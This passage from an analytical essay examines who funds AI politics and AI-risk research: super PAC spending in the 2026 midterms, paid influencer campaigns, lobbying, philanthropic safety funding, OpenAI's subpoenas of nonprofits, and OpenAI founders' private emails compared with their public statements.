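At least half of the $80 million came from donors other than Anthropic, and Public First Action does not have to name them. Anthropic disclosed its own gifts and stipulated that the group could not use them on elections. Even with that condition, the gifts can free up other donors' money for elections. If a group had $40 million from Anthropic and $40 million from others, and wanted to spend half of its money on public education and half on elections, the condition would not change its plans, because it could use Anthropic's money for education and the rest for elections. Without Anthropic's gift, it would have to pay for both out of $40 million.

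Meta has its own political committees. An anonymous online tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists Forge the Future, which works on state races in Texas, and Making Our Tomorrow, which works in Illinois. Two others, American Tech Excellence and META California, held $45 million and $20 million but were dormant. If the tracker is right, Meta set aside a sum comparable to Public First's, but its committees had spent a total of $1.9 million by June 2026.

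In March 2026, a former White House aide announced another pro-AI campaign, the Innovation Council. Bloomberg Law's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026) gives a planned budget, which does not show that the money was spent.

### What the totals count

Journalists and campaigners have published very different totals for AI money in the midterms, mostly because they measure different things. One dollar can appear in the records several times. Suppose a donor gives $20 million to Leading the Future, which passes it to Think Big, which spends it on advertisements. The two committees together report receipts of $40 million, though the donor gave only $20 million. White, in *Tech Influence Watch*, a tracker of crypto and AI money, warns readers not to add gifts, committee funds and spending together, because they are the same money at three stages.

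| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $526.6 million | Gifts from crypto and AI companies and people connected with them |
| $250 million | Spending by crypto and AI super PACs on the midterms, of which crypto spent about $170 million |
| Over $180 million | Gifts by AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and dark-money groups linked to the industry |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats |
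| $50.7 million | Spending by Leading the Future and Public First on primaries |
| $43.3 million | Spending by AI super PACs on congressional races up to June 2026 |

The figure of over $180 million comes from *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a report by Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money. The $79 million comes from White's tracker. The first figure is money given to the groups and the second is money they spent on congressional candidates, so the two are compatible. Leading the Future's leftover $20 million and Anthropic's restricted $40 million could explain about $60 million of the gap. Much of the rest probably went on staff, consultants, state races and advertising that did not support or oppose a candidate. This reconciliation is rough because some of the $79 million may have come from anonymous donors whom Campaign Legal Center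 could not count.

These sums are small for American elections. Koltai reports that political advertising in the 2026 midterms passed $11 billion, so AI super PACs accounted for less than 1%. Ecarma (2026), in *Disinformation, browbeating, and slop*, puts Elon Musk's spending at $446 million, more than five times what all the AI super PACs spent on congressional seats. Musk owns an AI company, but he was trying to elect Republicans in general, so counting his money as spending on AI policy would be misleading.

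### The fight over Alex Bores

The networks spent more on Alex Bores than on any other candidate. Bores, a former computer engineer who sits in the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, which requires major AI developers to report dangerous incidents. Leading the Future made him its top target when he ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan.

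It spent just over $8.1 million against Bores. Estimates of spending in his favour range from about $11 million for Public First Action (West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race*) to $19 million for all the super PACs that favoured AI safety (Fortune, 2026). Stan gives about $15 million for Public First. Sledge counts $21.3 million from the two main networks for and against Bores, which implies about $13 million in his favour. By every estimate, AI groups spent considerably more to support him than to oppose him.

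In early June Fortune described a commercial break during a televised debate in which three of the five advertisements were about Bores. The first, from Think Big, said he was "bought and sold" by corporate interests, though AI executives and investors were funding Think Big itself. In the second, a robotic voice introduced itself as the AI super PAC that Trump's biggest donors had designed to destroy Bores. The third praised him as a champion of the working class. Judging by Fortune's description, the ads focused on who was funding whom and contained very little about whether AI is dangerous.

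Micah Lasher won the primary on 23 June with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second. The retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, had chosen Lasher as his successor. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that a super PAC with money from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg also spent $10 million to help him. After winning, Lasher told the AI companies that he would not be taking his cues "from either of you".

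NOTUS counted Bores's defeat as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the network helped one supporter of regulation beat another for a seat in Congress. In *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Axios doubted that the result would deter future candidates from raising the subject. One election is not enough to establish whether the advertisements caused Bores's defeat, since Lasher also had Nadler's endorsement and Bloomberg's financial support.

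Leading the Future may have cared less about this seat than about deterring other politicians. Bores warned that the attacks would discourage state and federal lawmakers from regulating AI, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. By October he was more positive, saying the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

### The general election

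Both networks became more cautious after the primaries. In late October Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

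Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, although Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that Public First spent $960,000 in a primary to help Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican who went on to lose. Its successes included Manny Rutinel's victory in Colorado, where it had spent $600,000 against his opponent. Because Democrats did well that year, the results are poor evidence of what voters thought about AI regulation.

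Win rates are even less informative, because a super PAC can raise its rate by giving to candidates who are certain to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calls this the "back the winners" strategy. Fairshake claimed to have won about 92% of its races in 2026, but it won only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Donors may still benefit from backing a safe candidate, since a member of Congress who didn't need the money may be grateful for it or want it again. In October Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

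### Advertisements that don't mention AI

Koltai analysed more than 300 online video advertising campaigns for and against midterm candidates and found that the AI networks' advertisements often did not mention AI. With money from Leading the Future, Think Big promoted Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, as someone who had "fought back against MAGA", while its sister group American Mission promoted Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior".

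Public First's advertisements in Texas also left out AI. Its Republican super PAC backed Carlos De La Cruz and its Democratic one backed Colin Allred, each with advertisements that suited its party's view of Trump. The Texas Tribune (2026) had already reported the same omission in the state's primaries, where most of the AI-related money went to candidates who wanted fewer rules for the industry.

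Some advertisements discussed AI. In Kansas, a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future praised it and warned that left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders would try to regulate it for their own benefit. But most of Koltai's examples could have come from any party organisation. The most likely reason is that AI is unpopular, so an advertisement about Trump wins more votes.

This makes the super PACs a poor example of either exaggerating or dismissing AI risk. They were trying to influence which legislators would vote on AI laws, and they mostly didn't try to change voters' opinions about the danger. A voter could have watched one of these advertisements without learning that it had anything to do with AI.

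### Build American AI and paid influencers

Leading the Future tried to change opinions about AI through its nonprofit, Build American AI. In an Instagram video on 1 April 2026, the lifestyle influencer Melissa Strahle told her 1.4 million followers that AI let her focus on what mattered most and that the country needed to invest in American-made AI. She labelled the video an advertisement but did not say who paid for it. WIRED's *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* traced the money to Build American AI. The campaign also approached left-of-centre influencers through outside vendors, according to Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a critic's summary of WIRED's report.

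In November 2026, Philip Dowdell reported in Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to promote a series of articles, most of which favoured the AI industry. Dowdell thinks Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing company, organised the campaigns.

The evidence comes from the influencers' shortened links, which usually sent readers through an address called mycreator.studio before they reached the article. That address carried a code for the influencer and the campaign, which allowed clicks to be counted. Dowdell tied the address to Urban Legend because many of the links ended in a tag that named Urban Legend as the source of the traffic, and because links from another web domain, which WIRED had identified as Urban Legend's in 2022, had passed through the same address. Urban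 Legend's terms promised influencers a fee for each "conversion", such as a click or a sign-up.

Dowdell found more than 8,000 posts with these links. Most had nothing to do with AI, but at least two dozen campaigns were about it, each promoting a different web page. Only three of the promoted articles took a cautious or pro-safety view of AI. The most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI were too "woke" and that the Trump administration was right about China and computer chips, including Nvidia's sales there. Other articles attacked "AI doomers" or argued against regulation.

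The posts' link to Urban Legend is fairly strong, but Urban Legend's link to any particular client is weaker. One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. For other campaigns, Dowdell had to infer the client from who benefited. Several promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a dark-money group with ties to David Sacks. Others supported Nvidia's interests, but somebody else could have paid for them, and the tracking codes don't show that Nvidia did. Some of the articles attacked OpenAI, whose president helps to fund Leading the Future, so the campaigns probably had several clients with different aims. Urban Legend declined to comment.

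The count of three cautious articles also covers only the AI campaigns of one right-wing marketing company. A group that wanted to alarm people about AI might have hired a different company, and Dowdell's method would not have found influencers who used other links or no links.

Model Republic is a publication of The Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against what it sees as misconduct by AI companies. OpenAI subpoenaed the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, in 2025, so the group is in a dispute with part of the industry. It is unclear who funds Model Republic, and that question matters as much here as it does for Build American AI. The web links are still good evidence, because anyone can check where they lead. Johnston has also connected an AI-written news site to political consultants who worked with Leading the Future's network, according to the newsletter *The Influence Machine*.

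In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission, which enforces US campaign finance law, about how Leading the Future's super PACs Think Big and American Mission reported their spending. According to its statement *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026), each super PAC reported paying almost all of its money to a single company formed shortly after the super PAC itself. The complaint alleges that these were shell companies meant to hide what the super PACs were really buying. Bot Mutiny puts the amount that went through new Delaware corporations at more than $30 million. The commission has not ruled that anyone broke the law.

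Goldberg and Vandenberg's list of tactics includes hiding one's involvement, and paid posts that conceal the client are a clear example. Public First Action's donors are also anonymous. But a secret donor to an honest campaign deceives people only about who is paying. Manufacturing doubt also requires misrepresenting the facts, which praising American AI or supporting chip sales to China does not do, regardless of who pays for it.

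### Lobbying

Companies also pay lobbyists to talk to officials directly, and in the United States they must report how much they spend. In 2025 Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. These totals cover every subject a company lobbied on, and the forms list the subjects without dividing the money among them. Meta's total includes social media issues such as children's safety, so the gap between Meta and the other two is weak evidence of how much each cares about AI rules.

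European figures also don't show how much companies spent lobbying on the AI Act, let alone on rules about catastrophic risk. Companies report their own lobbying budgets to the European Union's transparency register. A 2025 tally of that register put the whole digital industry's spending at about €151 million a year, with Meta the largest spender at about €10 million.

### What the donors stood to gain

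Both sides of the debate over AI regulation have substantial funding, but the side that wants lighter rules has more. By the summer of 2026, Leading the Future had raised well over one and a half times as much as Public First and had passed about 40% more to its party super PACs. Meta's unspent $65 million would widen the gap if the company spent it.

Leading the Future's aims closely match its donors' interests. Andreessen Horowitz, one of those donors, invests in AI companies, which would save money under light rules and find one national rulebook easier to follow than fifty state ones. The donors may believe that such rules are best for everyone, but their donations aren't evidence of that belief, because they would have had the same reason to give if they cared only about profit.

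Anthropic's gifts are harder to interpret. They support safeguards that would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors, which counts a little in favour of its sincerity. But a company that markets itself as careful might gain customers if the law required every company to be careful, and Anthropic can afford to comply. The Campaign Legal Center reports that Anthropic is worth close to $1 trillion. The $40 million it gave is about 0.004% of that, an amount a company could easily spend on a cause it only half believed in.

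The money is also relevant to the charge of regulatory capture. If OpenAI had been seeking regulatory capture, its president, Greg Brockman, would have been an unlikely person to finance the main campaign against strict rules. Brockman may disagree with Altman, or OpenAI's leaders may have wanted licences in 2023 and changed their minds once they had more to lose. They may also have always hoped for a national law weak enough to be acceptable to them. The charge fits Anthropic better because its spending is at least consistent with its warnings, but the same would be true of a company that sincerely believed its warnings.

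## Who pays for research and advocacy on AI risk

Legislators rely on research and expert advice as well as on donations. Technology companies fund or have employed many of the academics who study AI, and a few very rich donors pay for much of the research and advocacy on catastrophic risk. Critics accuse both groups of buying the conclusions they want.

### Company money in universities

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) takes its title from Project Whitecoat, in which Philip Morris looked for European scientists with no tobacco ties who might testify against limits on second-hand smoke. Abdalla and Abdalla suspected that technology companies were doing something similar with computer scientists. They listed all 267 tenure-track research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto, then searched the professors' websites and CVs for links to fourteen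 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

| Professors | Had received grants or awards from the companies | Had any financial tie, including past jobs and student funding |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| At least one paper on AI ethics since 2015 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

These percentages leave out professors whose CVs gave too little information, which for grants was 118 of the 267. The true share with company grants could be anywhere from 29% to 73%. The 97% figure sounds worse than it is because it counts an old summer internship the same as a large grant. Professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have company grants than other AI professors, which suggests the companies were funding AI research in general rather than singling out ethicists.

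A more serious weakness is that Abdalla and Abdalla didn't check what the professors concluded. They acknowledge that they cannot prove any intent to influence academia, that four elite universities may not be typical, and that the analogy with tobacco is imperfect. They used the analogy partly to provoke a "negative gut reaction", because colleagues kept telling them that peer review was enough protection. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute has promoted their paper, according to Jacobin's *Big Tech Is Taking Cues From Big Tobacco’s Playbook*.

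Industry's share of AI research is lower when counted by papers than by people. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) found that 10% of papers at ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 acknowledged company funding, and that public bodies and nonprofits had funded 51%. Many more papers have company employees as authors. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) put the share at 28% for research on language models and related systems from 2000 to 2024. The field's main professional association did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest.

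### How a sponsor can shape research

The clearest example of interference comes from Google. Leaked documents show that it told some of its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their papers and required its policy and public relations staff to review papers on certain subjects, such as the effects of AI. In the same period, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, lost her job after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. This is good evidence that Google managed what its own employees published, but it doesn't show that Google controlled the professors it gave grants to.

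A sponsor can also influence a field without interfering in anyone's work. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls one way of doing this industrial selection. Suppose five researchers blame social media's harms on users and five blame the platforms' design. If a company funds only the first five, and the money lets each publish twice as much, two thirds of the papers will come from researchers who blame users, though nobody has changed their mind or written anything dishonest.

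The choice of statistical standard can also favour a sponsor. Meta's researchers counted a benefit to users' well-being as real if its p-value, the probability of a result at least that large arising by chance, was below 0.1. A study of the 2020 US election, which Meta ran with outside academics, found that people who left the platform were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump. The p-value was 0.015, but it rose to 0.076 after a correction for testing many hypotheses at once, so the researchers treated the effect as not significant. It would have counted under the standard Meta used for benefits. The stricter standard is better science, but applying it only to harms makes a product look safer than it is.

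The best measurements of company influence also come from research on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature* and related journals for industry ties. It found that 49% had recent ties to a technology company of a kind covered by the journals' rules on competing interests. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had such ties. Papers with ties were unusually common in research on why people share false headlines and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. The companies would probably welcome that emphasis, though the data can't show that their money caused it.

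### The missing study

Nobody appears to have compared the conclusions of sponsored and unsponsored papers on AI risk, as Barnes and Bero did for passive smoking. Bosten and Kleinberg leave the effect of company ties on findings to future work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) comes closest. It compares the topics of company and academic papers, and accuses company labs of severely neglecting the risks of AI systems already in use. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial advice. But only 6% of academic papers did, so most of the neglect can't be due to who paid for the research.

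A proper study of how funding affects research findings would be harder to design for AI than for tobacco. Every cigarette maker wanted the same answer about passive smoking. Meta would probably prefer researchers to find that catastrophic risk is negligible, while Anthropic might prefer them to find that it is serious but that a careful company can manage it. Grouping them as "industry" could hide a funding effect in each. The study would also need to include papers funded by philanthropists who worry about AI, because their grants could bias results in the other direction.

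### The donors behind the warnings

The largest of these philanthropies is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving has roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which donations do the most good.

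Coefficient Giving's spending on AI has grown quickly. According to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety research, security and training people to work in the field, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. The 2025 figure was about a third of its giving that year, which Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, put at over $1 billion. The rest went to causes such as global health and farm animal welfare.

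Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment. It also recently approved $68 million over three years for Epoch AI and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control even if they try to escape it. Most of this money pays for research and measurement, so it would be misleading to count it all as funding for spreading alarm.

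Some of Open Philanthropy's grants reach people who shape policy and opinion. Politico reported in 2023 that it was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. It has also supported the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose fellows have worked at the Los Angeles Times, NBC News, Bloomberg and The Guardian. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* calls this arrangement a "stenographer pipeline". The Dossier is the newsletter of Jordan Schachtel, the Innovation Council Action adviser whose articles were promoted by paid influencers.

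The Future of Life Institute got most of its money from one gift of cryptocurrency, then worth about $665 million, from Vitalik Buterin in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped start the institute and funds many other AI safety groups. He also led Anthropic's first large investment round, in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was another major donor until FTX collapsed in 2022 and he was convicted of fraud. FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic, and FTX's bankruptcy managers later sold the stake for $884 million (Fortune, 2025).

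Until recently, funding for AI safety was small compared with funding for other causes. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropists gave about twenty times as much to limiting climate change in 2023 ($9 billion to $15 billion) as they gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies roughly $450 million to $750 million for AI safety.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

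In November 2025 David Sacks blamed the American public's distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict rules or a halt to advanced AI. Weiss-Blatt traced over $1 billion of their funding to a few donors linked to effective altruism and argued that the movement was organised from the top down. Sacks added that 83% of people polled in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States, and attributed the difference to "propaganda money".

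The poll is poor evidence for this, because China and the United States differ in many other ways, including how freely people can criticise a government priority. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which aren't the fears the billionaires pay to publicise. Sacks also has interests of his own. Gizmodo reports that his venture capital firm, which says it has sold much of its AI holdings, invested in an AI start-up for government contractors while he was advising the president.

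The charge is stronger when it concerns who gains from Anthropic's success. In a post on X, Bass (2026) argued as follows:

1. Good Ventures, the main funder of AI safety groups, holds Anthropic shares that were worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about sixteen months later.
2. The same pool of money supports METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and journalists who write about AI danger.
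3. As Anthropic grows, these groups can expect more money, and if it failed they would lose much of it.
4. So they cannot judge Anthropic independently, and warnings will get louder as it grows, whatever the evidence.

Bass's figures are unaudited, but the rise in value is plausible. Longterm Wiki, a compiled and not very reliable source, also reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and Fortune (2026) put its value at $965 billion by June 2026. The same growth would turn $500 million into about $7.8 billion, before dilution from new shares.

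The personal ties are easier to verify. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic, and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Joe Carlsmith led research on AI risk at Open Philanthropy before moving to Anthropic in November 2025 (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). In a post quoted by the conservative group MRC Free Speech America (2026), Sacks also pointed out that members of President Biden's AI staff went to work for Anthropic.

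Research and advocacy on AI risk will probably receive more Anthropic money. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimates that the seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth was worth $37.8 billion when the company was valued at $380 billion. Anthropic has since listed on the stock market at a much higher value. Karnofsky has written that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might review its safety claims.

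In reply to these accusations, Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it sees enormous potential in AI and that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of the risks. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Tuna told Stanford PACS that more than $200 million of the money the organization directed in 2025 came from other donors. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. This contradicts Bass's claim that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", but not the weaker claim that some of its funders own Anthropic shares.

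Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety before Anthropic existed, so it can't have started in order to raise the value of Anthropic's shares. If Anthropic failed, Open Philanthropy's giving wouldn't end, because it could still draw on Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. But an honest belief about AI risk formed in 2015 may be harder to give up once $7.7 billion depends on a company that shares it.

A donor who owns Anthropic shares would probably want a particular kind of alarm, in which AI is dangerous enough to need evaluators and rules that Anthropic can meet, but not so dangerous that governments should stop Anthropic from building it. Bass and Sacks assume that such a donor would simply want more alarm. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient may just think PauseAI is ineffective, but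 Elmore's accusation fits the donors' financial interests better than Sacks's does.

### How the funding compares with tobacco's

The table compares both kinds of funding with the tobacco companies' research council on four features that made the council's work hard to trust.

| | Tobacco research council | Company money in AI research | Donor money for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Companies advertised the council but hid its purpose | Patchy, and some conferences don't ask for it | Coefficient lists many of its grants; some advocacy groups hide their donors |
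| Control over results | Lawyers refused to fund proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous | Companies vet their own scientists' papers; no known veto over university grantees | No known veto, but grantees need renewals |
| Stake in the conclusion | Direct | Direct when the research concerns the company's products | Indirect, through shares in Anthropic |
| Dependence on a few payers | Partial, since governments also funded cancer research | Partial for money, heavy for data and computing power | Heavy |

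Company money most resembles tobacco money in that the sponsor has a stake in the results and controls what its in-house scientists publish. The biggest problem with philanthropic money is how much the field depends on it. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it and Good Ventures provide "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding, and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Berger told Smith that Redwood's kind of safety work "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". A researcher who thought the danger was exaggerated would have few other places to apply for a grant, so the selection that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe for companies could also make this field sound more unanimous than it otherwise would.

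Grantees differ in how they guard against funders' influence. The Tarbell Center, which publishes Transformer, refuses money from frontier labs and currently from their employees, while Epoch AI accepts money from large labs. When Transformer published an article questioning whether Anthropic's wealth would create conflicts of interest, it disclosed in the article that Coefficient is its main funder. Researchers funded by the tobacco industry seldom made comparable disclosures.

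The separation between company money and donor money may not last. Berger estimated that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings could add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, warns that independent scrutiny of the labs is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Chen (2026), writing as an insider in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are already heavily exposed to AI and asks what would happen to the field in a crash. The OpenAI Foundation, another large new donor, shares all but one of its board members with the company, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. A nonprofit that depended on the foundation's grants would find it awkward to call OpenAI reckless.

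### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, a small nonprofit campaigning for SB 53, a California bill on the safety of frontier models. Krietzberg (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* that OpenAI subpoenaed both Encode and Calvin personally. According to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), at least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas, and the nonprofits described the demands as overly broad and intimidating.

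OpenAI said it needed evidence for its lawsuit with Elon Musk. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, according to The Decoder. Kwon also said that deputies routinely deliver subpoenas and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53.

Part of OpenAI's subpoena to Encode was reasonable. It asked about any role Musk had played in founding Encode and about the group's communications with Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whom Musk had reportedly tried to bring into a bid for OpenAI. A court might well want to know whether a rival was secretly paying for a brief. Calvin replied that no such documents existed, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*. But Calvin said OpenAI had also demanded private messages about SB 53, including some with legislators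 and former OpenAI employees, and it is hard to see what those had to do with Musk.

Tobacco companies went further than OpenAI did with its subpoenas when they worked with politicians to cut off the scientist Stanton Glantz's federal research funding. A judge can narrow or reject a subpoena like OpenAI's, but answering one involves legal fees that are minor for a large company and that a small charity may not be able to afford. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the affair "doesn't seem great". The subpoenas did not stop the bill, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025.

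## Whether private and sworn statements match public ones

Outsiders compared the tobacco companies' public statements with their private papers and found that the companies had misled the public. They caught ExxonMobil in a similar way. Researchers can apply the same test to AI executives. An executive who deliberately exaggerates the danger should sound calmer about it in private, and one who deliberately understates it should sound more worried. Sincere people, whether alarmed or dismissive, should say much the same thing to everyone.

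Private evidence varies in quality. An email records what somebody wrote at the time, but a former colleague's memory of a conversation can change over the years, especially after a quarrel. Even an email may not be frank if the writer wants something from the recipient.

### The founders' emails

In 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI, which he had helped found, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). By then the two sides had published years of the founders' correspondence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reprints much of it.

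On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so it would be good for somebody other than Google to do it first. In June he proposed a lab in which safety would be "a first-class requirement". The Verge's list of trial exhibits, *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), adds that in October he suggested a safety board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous.

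These emails agree with the blog post Altman had published that February, and he doesn't sound in them as if he privately thought the danger was nonsense. But he was writing to a billionaire whose money he wanted and who was already warning about AI in public, so he would have had a reason to sound worried even if he wasn't.

Musk's own emails are better evidence, because he was the one giving the money. In November 2015 he told Altman that he would spend time on the lab even at the expense of SpaceX and Tesla, because if he really believed that AI was "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat", he should act on it. In February 2016 he wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

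Much of the fear in these emails is about who will control AI. In September 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two other founders, told Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and that the terms he wanted would let him become the dictator. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that equals or surpasses people.) People who thought AGI was a sales pitch would have had little reason to argue about this among themselves, though the founders were also dividing up shares in a company that might become very valuable.

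The emails also show the founders planning how to present their claims. In June 2015 Altman was preparing a public letter calling for regulation, and he wanted to hold it until the lab was under way so that he could present it as the thoughts of someone building AI. He also expected more people to support the letter after its release. The timing was strategic, even if he believed every word. On the other hand, Musk wanted a name for the lab that "doesn't sound too ominous". A company that planned to promote itself through fear would probably have been less concerned about an ominous name.

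The founders' private and public statements clearly differed on one subject, openness. Altman's draft of the launch announcement in December 2015 promised to spread AI technology "as broadly as possible". Less than a month later, Sutskever told the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied, "Yup."

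Sutskever was answering a warning that an unscrupulous person could use published research to build an unsafe AI. The founders were therefore more worried in private than their announcement suggested, the opposite of what the advertising theory predicts. They didn't hide the worry for long. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for *Wired* magazine that said OpenAI might later hold back dangerous technology but left out the part about recruitment.

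### What colleagues wrote about Altman

*Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026), an investigation published in The New Yorker in April 2026, drew on two collections of private papers. The first consisted of memos that Sutskever sent to three other members of OpenAI's board in autumn 2023, shortly before the board briefly fired Altman. An unsigned summary of the article, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, describes about seventy pages of workplace messages, personnel documents and commentary. The memos accused Altman of deceiving executives and board members, including about safety procedures, and listed "Lying" first among his habits. The second collection, according to Tech Brew, was more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while working at OpenAI.

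One episode in Amodei's notes concerns OpenAI's 2018 charter, which promised that if a careful rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. In 2019, while OpenAI was negotiating an investment from Microsoft, Amodei put this promise at the top of his safety demands, and Altman agreed to keep it. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. According to the article, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him and then got a colleague to confirm it. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

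The contract could show whether the provision existed, but only the people in the room know what Altman said about it. Notes taken at the time are better evidence than memories from years later, but they still give only one side of an argument. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) notes that Sutskever and Amodei both left to found their own AI companies.

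The article also describes a slide presentation that Page Hedley, OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, gave executives in 2017 on how to avert a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps through a coalition of AI labs that would work with an international body like NATO. The slides show that OpenAI was discussing the danger internally years before ChatGPT. Alexander also quotes a passage, based on Hedley's memory of the meeting, in which Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

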